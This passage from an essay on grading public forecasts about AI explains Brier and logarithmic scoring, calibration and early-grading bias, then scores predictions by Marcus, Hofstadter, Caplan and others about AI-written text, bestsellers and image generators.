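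Most public predictions don't state a probability. If a researcher reads "I think it happens this year" as between 60 and 90 percent, a failed prediction scores between 0.36 and 0.81. Reporting both ends of that range is more honest than choosing 75 percent and reporting 0.56, particularly if the choice of probability changes which forecaster scores better.

The final crowd forecast on RAND's streaming-film question was 1 percent, and no such film appeared, so the Brier score is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. This near-perfect score is weak evidence of skill, because the archived forecast is the last one before the question closed, presumably when little time was left for a surprise. Forecasts of 5 and 10 percent would have scored 0.0025 and 0.01, and differences this small barely affect an average.

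A single "no" also cannot show whether 1 percent was the right probability. If 100 such questions each have a forecast of 1 percent and one event happens, as expected, the 99 "no" outcomes score 0.0001 each and the one "yes" scores 0.9801. The average is 0.0099, and the one "yes" contributes 99 percent of the total. A set of questions that all resolved "no" is therefore weak evidence of how well the crowd judged small chances.

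A question with a far-off deadline can still be easy. Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score* gives the example of whether a million people will spend more than a year on Mars before 2035, where physics makes "no" a fairly clear answer. The RAND result shows only that the crowd did not expect a major streaming service to offer an AI film within months. Someone who expected an AI film in 2026 and someone who expected none this century could both have answered 1 percent.

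The logarithmic score is stricter about confident mistakes. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

ln(probability of the actual outcome)

The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers. RAND's crowd gave 99 percent to "no", so it scores ln(0.99) = −0.01. If a film had appeared, the score would have been ln(0.01) = −4.6. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99 percent and 99.9 percent. The 99.9 percent forecast scores only 0.009 higher if it is right, but 2.3 lower if it is wrong.

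Taken literally, "AI will never do this" means a probability of 0. Under the logarithmic score, one counterexample would then give the speaker a score of minus infinity, which would make their average minus infinity too. Metaculus avoids this by limiting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. A researcher scoring columnists needs a similar limit, but a wider margin, such as 2 percent, seems fairer to people who were writing prose and did not expect it to be scored. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so it is the safer main measure for a collection like this.

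Both formulas are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A simpler rule would make the score equal to the probability given to the correct outcome, but Metaculus shows why this fails with the example of a fair die landing on six. A forecaster who gives the true probability of one in six, or about 17 percent, scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5 percent scores 0.80. People interviewed by magazines in 2022 were not trying to game a score, but an improper rule would still rank those who exaggerated above those who reported their doubts accurately.

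Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, is checked separately by grouping forecasts by confidence and counting how many in each group came true. Open Philanthropy did this in 2022 with 743 scored predictions. Staff were reasonably well calibrated except above 90 percent confidence, where only slightly more than half the events happened, though that group contained just eight predictions. Their average Brier score was 0.217, not far below the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent, because most of their probabilities were not much higher for events that happened than for events that did not. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Someone who gives every randomly chosen share price a 50 percent chance of rising may be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help investors choose between shares.

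### Scoring a date

When a forecaster names a date, the signed error is the predicted date minus the actual date. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, so a forecast of January 1, 2025 for the first home image generator comparable to DALL-E 2 has an error of +2.4 years and is too bearish. A hypothetical forecast of September 1, 2023 for the first AI-made series on a major streaming service would have an error of −3.2 years and be too bullish, if *Castle Walls* is the first and we take the date of Barmack's article as the actual date.

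If the milestone still hasn't happened, the researcher knows only the minimum error. A prediction for December 31, 2023 that remained unmet on December 5, 2026 was too bullish by at least 2.9 years, and the record should say "at least". Errors of +3 and −3 years average to zero, so the signed average should be reported with the average size of the errors, ignoring the sign. It also helps to report how far ahead each person was predicting, because missing by a year is much worse for a forecast made six months ahead than for one made ten years ahead.

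Some forecasters give a spread of dates. Take an invented forecaster who considers, in January 2022, when software will first turn one sentence into a convincing one-minute video. She gives a 10 percent chance that it will happen by the end of 2023, 50 percent by the end of 2026 and 90 percent by the end of 2032. Suppose, again as pure invention, that it happens on the last day of 2024. That is one third of the way from her 10 percent date to her 50 percent date. If her probability rises steadily between them, the position of the actual date in her distribution is

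10% + ⅓ × (50% − 10%) = 23%

She had given a 23 percent chance that it would happen that early or earlier. The signed error from her middle date is +2 years, which makes her look clearly too bearish. She looks less so when judged by the outcome's position in her forecast distribution, since she expected about one milestone in four to come at least this early.

The position of one actual date within a forecast is very weak evidence, but the positions of several can show a consistent error. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about half of the actual dates should fall below the 50 percent point and about a tenth below the 10 percent point. If seven of ten fall below the 50 percent point, she may be predicting dates that are too late, though a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get seven or more by chance 17 percent of the time. That figure assumes the milestones are independent, but a single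 advance in image generation could bring several forward at once, which would make the evidence even weaker.

The logarithmic score also works for dates, using the density, or probability per year, that the forecaster assigned to the time of the event. The invented forecaster spread 40 percent over three years, or 0.133 per year, so she scores ln(0.133) = −2.0. A rival who put half of his probability on 2024, spread evenly over the year, would score ln(0.5) = −0.7. Someone who spread everything evenly over 50 years would score ln(0.02) = −3.9. The rival scores highest because his forecast was both specific and right, which the position alone does not show.

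### The bias of grading early

A researcher who grades forecasts before most of their dates have passed will mainly find errors in which a milestone arrived earlier than predicted. These errors are visible as soon as the milestone arrives, while a milestone can't be counted as late until its predicted date has passed. In this invented example, a forecaster predicts how many years after the forecast each of ten milestones will arrive.

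| Milestone | Forecast year | Actual year | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| D | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| E | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| F | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| G | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| H | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| I | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| J | 9 | 10 | −1 |

At the end of year one, only A and B have happened. Both came sooner than forecast, with an average error of +2 years, so the forecaster looks far too bearish. She could not yet look too bullish, because none of her forecast dates has arrived. By the end of year ten, five milestones have come early and five late, and the average error is zero.

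Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect with a simulation of 100,000 events. For each event, the simulated forecaster gave the true probability that it would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the forecasts at ten points, counting only those with a known outcome. At every check before the last, events seemed to happen more often than forecast.

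The bias also appears in real data. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and found that 35 of them (1.7 percent) had deadlines still in the future. Those 35 were in the data only because the events had already happened. Including them raised the frequency of "yes" relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

The remedy is to keep only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, even if that means discarding some known outcomes. In the invented example, a researcher at the end of year five who counts every milestone that has happened gets six errors averaging +0.7 years. One who counts the milestones due by then finds three early (A, B and E) and three late (C, D and F). In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend a more general version of this test, which keeps a question only if the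 grader could have confirmed every possible answer by the grading date. They found that at least 3.8 percent of one published set of questions and 10 percent of another failed it.

Waiting until a prediction's deadline to score it can seem absurd. If someone said in 2022 that a milestone would take until 2040, and it happened in 2025, they were badly wrong, but the mistake would not count until 2040. Discarding predictions with distant deadlines also leaves mostly short-term ones, which come disproportionately from people who expected rapid change.

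Both objections disappear if the researcher asks whether each forecast implied that the milestone would happen by December 5, 2026. A forecast of 2040 implies "no", which can be checked now whether or not the milestone has happened. The researcher can then credit forecasters who were right to expect a later date, as well as penalize those whose dates were too late. The text can still report an individual error of +15 years for a milestone that was forecast for 2040 and happened in 2025, as long as the average excludes it.

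For forecasts with probabilities, this works best if the forecaster gave chances for several dates. If there is only one, such as 40 percent within ten years, Lehmann suggests estimating the others by assuming, for instance, that the risk is the same every year. That would give about 18 percent for the first four years. Equal yearly risk is plausible for earthquakes, Lehmann's example, but less so for a technology in which each year's work builds on the last.

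Forecasting platforms have to prevent people from exploiting the same asymmetry while a question is open. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can settle early only as "yes", so users could exploit this by starting near 100 percent and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approaches. To prevent this, Metaculus averages scores over the full planned life of the question and scores the time after an early settlement as zero.

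### Baselines and half credit

A Brier score of 0.15 can be very good or poor, depending on the questions. It is usually compared with 0.25, the score of someone who always answers 50 percent. Open Philanthropy considers this a reasonable baseline for its own staff because about half of the events they forecast happen. The baseline is far too easy to beat on sets of questions about striking new achievements with near deadlines, because most of the answers are "no".

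The "nothing changes" baseline is harder to beat than a coin flip when few milestones happen. It gives every new milestone a probability of 0, so its Brier score equals the share that happened. If two out of ten happen, it scores 0.20, so a forecaster who scores 0.22 does better than the coin flip but worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of AI. On the RAND question, the baseline scores a perfect 0, slightly better than the crowd. If eight out of ten milestones happen, it scores 0.80 and almost anyone can beat it. The comparison therefore depends heavily on who chose the milestones, and "nothing changes" would score badly on a list drawn up in 2026 from memorable successes.

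"The trend continues" is usually the more demanding baseline when a field is moving fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the longest convincing AI clip lasted five seconds at the end of 2022 and that this length had been doubling every year. The trend would reach one minute after 3.6 years, in the summer of 2026. If the first convincing one-minute clip actually appeared at the end of 2024, the baseline's error is +1.6 years. A forecaster who had said the end of 2025 was too bearish by a year, but was closer than the baseline and so knew something that the trend did not capture.

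The researcher must draw the trend only from figures available on the day of the forecast. The researcher still has some freedom to choose what to measure and where to start, so it is worth trying two or three reasonable trends. For another comparison, the researcher can move all of a group's forecasts earlier or later and see whether the score improves, as Levermore (2023) did with a 2016 survey of AI researchers.

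To give half credit for a prediction that nearly came true, it is better to average the scores for "yes" and "no" than to set the outcome o at 0.5. With averaging, a forecaster who gave 90 percent gets (0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 2 = 0.41 and one who gave 50 percent gets 0.25. Setting o at 0.5 would give the first forecaster (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 and the second a perfect 0 on a question that nobody could settle.

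The averaged score is always 0.25 higher than the score from setting o at 0.5. The choice of method therefore doesn't change the gap between two people who answered the same question, but it greatly changes comparisons across different questions. With o set at 0.5, people who make vague predictions get half credit more often and look more accurate than people who make specific ones.

Many half credits are unnecessary. A compound claim that was half right can be split into one success and one failure. If a milestone arrived six months late, the deadline forecast failed, and the signed error records that it missed by only six months. If a film existed but no service would buy it, the prediction succeeded at one level of achievement and failed at another. The remaining cases are real disagreements over evidence, such as whether AI wrote most of a novel whose author denies it. For those, the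 averaged score is a fair way to record that the judges could not tell.

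## Predictions about AI-written text

Much of the best-known sceptical writing about AI text describes what GPT-3 got wrong at the time and makes few predictions, so most of it doesn't count towards the score. The firmest dated forecasts come from 2022 and early 2023 and concern essays, exams, understanding novels and the bestseller list.

### Grape juice and nonsense questions

In August 2020, three months after OpenAI described GPT-3, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model wrote well but understood almost nothing. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague with access typed in the openings of short stories and recorded how GPT-3 continued them. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with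 stained suit trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

Their explanation was that GPT-3 had learned which words tend to follow which, and that phrases about drinking something you can't smell often come before a death. GPT-2, the previous model, had failed in the same ways, and they thought a hundred times more data had helped only a little.

These failures were selected from a small set of trials, so they don't give an error rate, but they were real faults of GPT-3. Only one sentence reads like a forecast, the claim that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". It gives no date and no test of trustworthiness. If scored at the end of 2023, it would probably count as right, because GPT-4 still invented facts. But later models differed from GPT-3 in more than the amount of data, so they don't test the strict claim about data alone. The sentence belongs with the disputed entries,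 outside the main score.

Marcus and Davis's best argument was about reliability. GPT-3 got the juice question right when they recast it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. Optimists took results like this as proof that the model had the knowledge and had merely misread the question. Marcus and Davis granted that GPT-3 could get such a question right, but replied that it wasn't reliable because users can't know in advance which wording will work.

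Test questions also lose value once they are public. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a second attempt at questions GPT-3 had failed, including one about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had first rambled about corn and krill, but now gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The post's title hints at the suspicion that OpenAI was fixing well-known failures one by one. Whether or not it was, a correct answer to a well-known question is weak evidence that a model can answer unfamiliar ones.

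*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist in June 2022, describes how the cognitive scientist and a colleague asked GPT-3 questions that have no sensible answer. The model gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and said that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea.

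He accepted that networks which could also see, hear and act might eventually recognise absurd questions, and he did not predict that the fault would last. His only forecast with a timescale was that machine consciousness was at least decades away, and he immediately asked readers not to hold him to it. A judge couldn't resolve this forecast because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

A reply soon appeared on the forum LessWrong. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* and the discussion below it describe starting the test with an instruction to answer "yo be real" to any nonsense question. GPT-3 then rejected many absurd questions and still answered ordinary ones. But when one reader tried the instruction, GPT-3 also rejected a reasonable question about the great-grandparents of President Warren Harding, though another reader got better answers by changing the settings.

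Another commenter objected that the instruction gives away most of the answer. Suppose, using the commenter's rough guesses, that a model starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that a question is nonsense. To become 80 percent sure that it is, the model needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000, from 1:9,999 to 4:1. After a warning that nonsense is coming, the starting probability might be one in three, and the evidence only has to multiply the odds by eight. A crude cue, such as the rarity of the words "transport Egypt", could be enough, without the model understanding how big Egypt is.

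ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than six months after Hofstadter's article, largely ended the dispute over his own examples. Commenters in the same discussion reported that it got them right without being warned first.

Better-disguised nonsense remained a problem for much longer. Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, reports on a test of 100 questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. The 88 model set-ups tested clearly rejected between 2 and 91 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came top, and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.4, rejected 48 percent. Extra reasoning time often made the results worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, so the ranking calls for some caution, and all these companies have since released newer models. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better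 at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models began to reject most such questions only towards the end of 2025. Hofstadter didn't forecast in 2022 that most models would still accept well-disguised nonsense three years later, but such a forecast would have been right.

### Hofstadter's change of view

A year after the Economist article, Hofstadter told a podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. Part of the interview is transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, posted in June 2023. He recalled thinking that computers would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind, but he now expected machines to eclipse people "soon". Part of him expected this in five years, part of him in twenty, and part of him had no idea.

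None of this can enter the main score yet. Five years from the interview is 2028 and twenty is 2043. Hofstadter recalled the earlier figure of hundreds of years after he had changed his mind, so it isn't a record of a prediction either. It fits his admission in 2022 that he had never expected to see such achievements in his lifetime. The person who posted the transcript adds that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. If so, his public scepticism about GPT-3 never fully reflected what he expected.

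Hofstadter changed his mind a lot about how capable machines would become, but much less about whether their prose had a thinker behind it. When GPT-4 produced a text in his voice about why he wrote his most famous book, he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*. In a later letter, which Marcus republished in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he dismissed chatbots' writing about their own awareness as glib and empty. His views on capability and on thinking need separate records, and only those on capability can ever have a date.

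### The college essay

A week after ChatGPT's launch, Marche (2022) predicted in The Atlantic article *The College Essay Is Dead* that AI would soon disrupt the undergraduate essay. Marche, who had once taught Shakespeare, gave a B+ to a paragraph on learning styles that a British professor had produced with GPT-3. He remarked that it read like filler, but that most student essays did too.

In a passage that people seldom quote, Marche predicted that academia would take ten years to face the new situation: two for students to work out the technology, three more for professors to realise that students were using it, and five for administrators to decide what to do. Counted from publication, those stages end in December of 2024, 2027 and 2032.

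The first two stages were already under way. Marche mentioned a New Zealand student who had admitted in May 2022 to using AI for papers, and quoted Kevin Bryan, a professor in Toronto, who had announced within days of ChatGPT's release that teachers could no longer set take-home exams or homework. *Why We Must Fight the Demise of the Essay* (RealClearBooks, 2025) recounts that by the summer of 2025 the English professor Hua Hsu was asking in the New Yorker what would happen after AI had destroyed college writing. If professors in general had noticed by then, Marche's prediction for the second stage was too bearish by about two and a half years. A date in 2023 seems more plausible, and would make the error more than four years.

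The third stage isn't due until 2032, and whoever judges it will have to decide whether "academia" means the first university to adopt a policy or the last.

The headline, if scored at all, needs a separate record because editors usually write headlines. "Dead" has no deadline or threshold. A checkable version might be that fewer than half of humanities courses at a fixed list of universities still assign a take-home essay. A fall in that figure would not all be due to ChatGPT. RealClearBooks points out that the SAT, the American college admissions test, made its essay optional in 2016 and announced in January 2021 that it would drop the essay, almost two years before ChatGPT existed. The headline overstated how quickly the essay would disappear. Professors noticed the problem far sooner than the article forecast.

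### Caplan's midterm exams

The economist Bryan Caplan made a prediction that is much easier to score. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he published *AI Bet!*, which set out the terms of a $500 bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI. By January 30, 2029, an AI of Barnett's choosing will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A minus on at least five of them. Caplan grades the exams, which is a conflict of interest, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who may throw out an exam and replace it with an older one.

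Caplan argued from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. He thought at least 95 percent of new technologies are heavily oversold, and saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. A reader objected in the comments that someone who follows this rule will usually be right but will miss every technology that matters. Caplan's betting record was a fair answer to that objection. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row.

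About three months later, GPT-4 took the exam on which ChatGPT had got its D. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which was above the 60 needed for an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. GPT-4 got full marks for explaining what two economists had argued, but only three out of ten on a basic supply-and-demand question about licensing mechanics.

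Caplan first suspected that his blog post had entered the training data, though friends assured him that it had not. He then gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course with no past exams. Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class. Some readers complained that he had taken marks off several answers because they didn't match his opinions, which would mean the score was too low.

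The bet covers six exams, so two results cannot settle it, but researchers can already score the expectations Caplan revealed. He would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He was clearly too pessimistic about AI, because the first A came when he expected a C, and at least three years before he expected anything better than a B.

His expectations also imply a rough probability. If an AI has a 50 percent chance of an A on each exam, and the results are independent, its chance of at least five As out of six is

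(6 + 1) ÷ 64 ≈ 11%

The same model would take all six exams, so a good result on one would make good results on the others more likely, and the true figure should be higher. After the first A, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15 percent. His estimate of the chance that he would lose had risen from about 11 percent to between 85 and 90 percent in about three months. If Barnett wins, the first estimate has a Brier score of 0.79 and the second between 0.01 and 0.02. The researcher should keep both estimates. Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, and few public forecasters admit an error so quickly.

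### Understanding a novel by 2029

On May 30, 2022, Elon Musk said that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. The next day, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. A week later, Musk had not replied, and other people had raised the stake to $500,000.

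Marcus thought that methods based on large amounts of data would keep failing in unusual situations, where there is little data to learn from. New methods would have to move from the laboratory into working products, and seven years might not be long enough.

In June 2024 he added that a single system must achieve all three things. He called this a clarification, and it fits a bet about *general* intelligence. But it also makes the bet harder for him to lose, so a careful collection would list the 2024 version separately. The change does not affect the individual items.

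His prediction about novels is that AI will not be able to "read a novel and reliably answer questions" about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, including questions that go beyond the literal text. When he wrote it, a novel was far too long for GPT-3 to take in at once, but later models have room for a whole one.

By December 2024, Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* stood at 99 percent for success before 2030, with 402 forecasters. A companion question stood at 96 percent for AI managing more than two of the five items. If a judge reads Marcus's "will not" as 95 percent confidence, his Brier score on the novel prediction will be 0.90 if AI succeeds and 0.0025 if it fails. The crowd's score would be 0.0001 or 0.98, respectively.

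The 99 percent on Metaculus is a forecast, and the site showed no resolution next to it. The prediction is hard to score because of the word "reliably". A convincing test would use novels published after the model's training ended, so that the model could not repeat other people's reviews. People who had read the books would write the questions, and the model would pass if it scored as well as attentive human readers. Marcus will probably be proved wrong on any reasonable version of that test. The item should stay open until somebody runs one, or until 2029, the year he named.

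### The AI-written bestseller

Forecasters have been much less sure about AI selling a novel than about AI reading one. Metaculus has two questions about an AI-written New York Times bestseller, *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* and *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022). Surveys of AI researchers had covered the topic years earlier. The page for the second Metaculus question also shows a related question about 2050.

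| Metaculus question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book by a language model on the list before 2030 | December 2024 | 266 | 65% |
| The same question | October 2025 | 270 | 52% |
| Date of the first AI-generated book on the list | October 2025 | 99 | October 25, 2029 |
| At least a quarter of number-one fiction bestsellers mainly AI-written by 2050 | October 2025 | 132 | 25% |

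The forecasts on the two main questions are close. The median date for one was October 25, 2029, which means a 50 percent chance by then, and the forecast for the other was 52 percent for the period ending about two months later.

The chance fell from 65 to 52 percent while the models improved, partly because less time remained. If the chance is the same every year, 65 percent over five years becomes about 58 percent after ten months in which nothing happens. Forecasters must have become more doubtful for it to fall from 58 to 52 percent. Newcomers can hardly explain that drop, because there were only four more forecasters. Perhaps forecasters had concluded that the obstacle was publishers and readers rather than the quality of the prose.

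A shortage of AI-written books has not been the obstacle. According to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026), more than four million books came out in the United States in 2025, a third more than the year before, and 3.5 million of them were self-published. The magazine cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found at least a little AI-generated text in about half of the 2025 books sold on Amazon, up from 23 percent in 2023. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports a study that found thousands of self-published Amazon books that were at least 50 percent AI-generated.

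The romance novelist Coral Hart told The Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, as Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports. That is at least one every two days or so. Her reason is commercial, and Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes her view that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a new book at least once a month. The total is Hart's own count, and Entangled Text sells AI writing tools, so it has an interest in stories like hers.

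Sceptics can fairly reply that 370 romances don't prove them wrong, because they never denied that AI could write fluently. In 2020 Marcus and Davis called GPT-3's syntax "perfectly fluent" and did not doubt that people could use it to write entertaining surrealist fiction. Hofstadter granted that its prose sounded fluent and coherent on a huge range of subjects. The sceptics denied that the model had concepts behind the words. Marking them wrong because Amazon is full of AI-written books would mean scoring a prediction they did not make.

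The reply has limits. Marcus and Davis also called incoherence GPT-3's "constant companion", and a novel that stays coherent for 200 pages counts against anyone who expected the incoherence to last, at least if no human editor fixed the plot. The reply also does not help with the exam bet or the item on understanding novels, which depend on correct answers. A claim that no possible output would show understanding cannot be refuted, so it is not a forecast. Marcus avoided this problem in 2022 by naming tasks and a year.

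### Bestsellers that nobody admits to

Publishers have given authors strong reasons to keep quiet about using AI. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its spring 2027 edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed use of AI, according to Entangled Text. Hachette had earlier withdrawn *Shy Girl* in a similar case. Suspicion alone can be enough for a book to be dropped. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* covers Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*. She denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research prove it.

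According to The Week, fourteen publishers bid for the American rights to Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a Macmillan imprint agreed to pay more than $2 million. The deal collapsed in July 2026, when Falade's agents withdrew their support because of concerns about AI. He says he used AI only for research. If AI did write much of the book, publishers had already accepted AI fiction at the top of the market without knowing it. If he is telling the truth, a human author lost the deal on suspicion alone. A scorer has no good way to tell which is true, so the book cannot count as evidence for any forecast.

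Hart advises authors not to tell readers that they used AI. Amazon's self-publishing service still requires authors to report AI-generated content, but these reports do not give the public a date. As AI prose becomes more convincing, readers are less likely to detect authors who don't disclose using it. By July 2026 the Arabic-language site Annabaa had published an opinion piece, *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*, whose title asks whether the first AI-written novel had entered the bestseller lists. The writer argued that a boycott of suspected authors might work if there were a way to verify their use of AI, but that there is none.

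None of the books in these disputes is an acknowledged AI-written New York Times bestseller. Hart's pen names and the publishers' cancellations don't show whether an unacknowledged one exists. AI text has become so common on Amazon that it would be a little surprising if no book on the list since 2023 contained any. But containing some AI text doesn't make a book AI-written, and bestsellers come disproportionately from large publishers, where editors and lawyers check for AI text.

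An author's secrecy about using AI can change whether a forecast is judged too early or too late. If a novel written almost entirely by AI reached the list in June 2025 and its author confessed in June 2031, the Metaculus estimate of October 2029 would be 4.4 years too late measured against the date the novel reached the list, but 1.6 years too early measured against the confession. The "before 2030" question might have closed as "no" more than a year before anyone learned that the answer was "yes".

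As with Friedberg's prediction about a novel, the most workable milestone requires a public acknowledgement that AI wrote most of the book. A judge can date the acknowledgement, but it reflects candour and public tolerance as much as writing ability. Forecasts about writing ability need a different test, such as whether readers or publishers choose an AI-written manuscript when they don't know its origin. The bestseller forecasts should be marked "unresolved" in December 2026, with a note that an undisclosed AI-written bestseller may already exist, which would make the forecasts too pessimistic.

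## Predictions about image generators

The best-known bet on image generators led to a premature claim of victory, an outside panel and furious complaints about the panel's verdict, even though pictures should be easier to judge than novels. Anyone can see whether a fox in a picture is wearing lipstick, but deciding whether AI wrote a novel can depend on what the author admits. The bet grew out of a dispute over compositionality in the spring of 2022. DALL-E 2 and Imagen could draw most things a caption named, but they often confused which thing was doing what.

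### The horse and the astronaut

A picture of an astronaut riding a horse had become closely associated with DALL-E 2. In May 2022 Marcus considered the reverse prompt, "a horse riding an astronaut", working from examples that Google and people with access to Imagen had posted. All four of Imagen's attempts failed.

Defenders suggested that Imagen's failure to draw a horse riding an astronaut was a sensible response to an absurd request, or a result of its training pictures. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw the scene by rewording the request. Marcus argued that this ruled out both explanations. Since Imagen could draw the scene, he reasoned, the fault had to lie in the link between the words and the picture.

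That much follows closely from what he observed. Marcus then inferred that Imagen did not understand the phrase, and he doubted that it understood "an astronaut riding a horse" either. It might be doing something like keyword matching, which gives the right picture whenever the prompt asks for the usual arrangement.

He went too far in writing that the failure could have only one explanation. A system might take in word order but give it too little weight, so that it draws the usual arrangement whenever the scene is odd. Conwell and Ullman (2022) raised this possibility a few months later in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. The difference matters for forecasting because ordinary improvements can strengthen a weak signal, while a missing ability may need a new design.

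Marcus gave no dates. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to build a system that works out the meaning of a sentence from its parts and grammar, a claim about the state of research in 2022. He also called it "just wishful thinking" to expect full sensitivity to grammar from systems that treat phrases as strings of text and never work out their structure. That remark covers future systems of the same design, so it belongs with the disputed entries. He admitted that he was speculating and might be wrong, though he doubted it.

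### Three tests of DALL-E 2

Marcus already had some evidence from his own trials. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) describes a test in which the three researchers gave DALL-E 2 fourteen captions designed to be difficult and looked at ten pictures for each. At least one picture was completely right for five of the captions, but no caption had all ten right. When asked for a tug-of-war between a donkey and an octopus, DALL-E 2 drew a donkey, a rope, a cat and a many-legged creature, but never got more than one of the relations between them right.

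They pointed out that the proper standard depends on the use. A graphic artist who picks the best of ten pictures can accept nine failures, but that failure rate would be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. The same trial therefore gives a success rate of 36 percent or zero, depending on the standard. Results also varied between similar requests. Five of ten oil paintings of a couple caught in the rain "with no umbrellas" were correct, but only two were correct when they repeated the request in almost the same words.

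Conwell and Ullman ran a larger and more careful test. They chose 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping", and made five prompts for each by combining simple objects and characters at random. They collected the first 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all, and 169 people marked the ones that matched the prompt. On average, people accepted a picture 22 percent of the time, and no relation reached 50 percent.

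The results for individual prompts show a pattern that supports Marcus but isn't visible in the average. People accepted 87 percent of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11 percent for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup, but not a cup on a spoon. If it had a general grasp of "touching" or "on", the choice of objects should matter much less.

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) widened the test to eight features of grammar, including negation, word order and comparison. They prompted DALL-E 2 in August and October 2022 and reported the first pictures it produced. It drew much the same scenes for a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog, and it gave a handbag to a woman who was supposed to have none. When they asked for a man drinking water and a woman drinking orange juice, it gave both people orange juice.

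These were simple pass-or-fail judgements, so they show the kinds of error better than the rate. But Leivada and colleagues drew the boldest conclusion, suggesting that the failures were more than technical details and reflected a "qualitative difference" between human language and the principles behind current AI. Conwell and Ullman had left open whether the cause was minor or deep. Neither team named a year or said that later systems would fail too, so their conclusions can at most be listed with Marcus's remark among the disputed forecasts.

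### A $100 bet on five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote after DALL-E 2 botched his designs for stained-glass windows that he expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor also said that Alexander had wrongly predicted in 2020 that language models would have about 100 trillion parameters by 2022.

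Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* why he was confident. He had given a newer version of GPT-3 two sets of questions that Marcus had used to expose failures in GPT-2 and the original GPT-3. It got between five and seven of nine right in one set, and four and a half of six in the other. He therefore expected OpenAI to release a DALL-E 3 "in a year or two" that was much bigger, otherwise basically the same, and able to solve all these problems. He stressed that Marcus might still be right that such systems lack real intelligence.

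The two agreed on terms in June 2022. On June 1, 2025, they would have the image generator Alexander judged best make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, would settle any disagreement.

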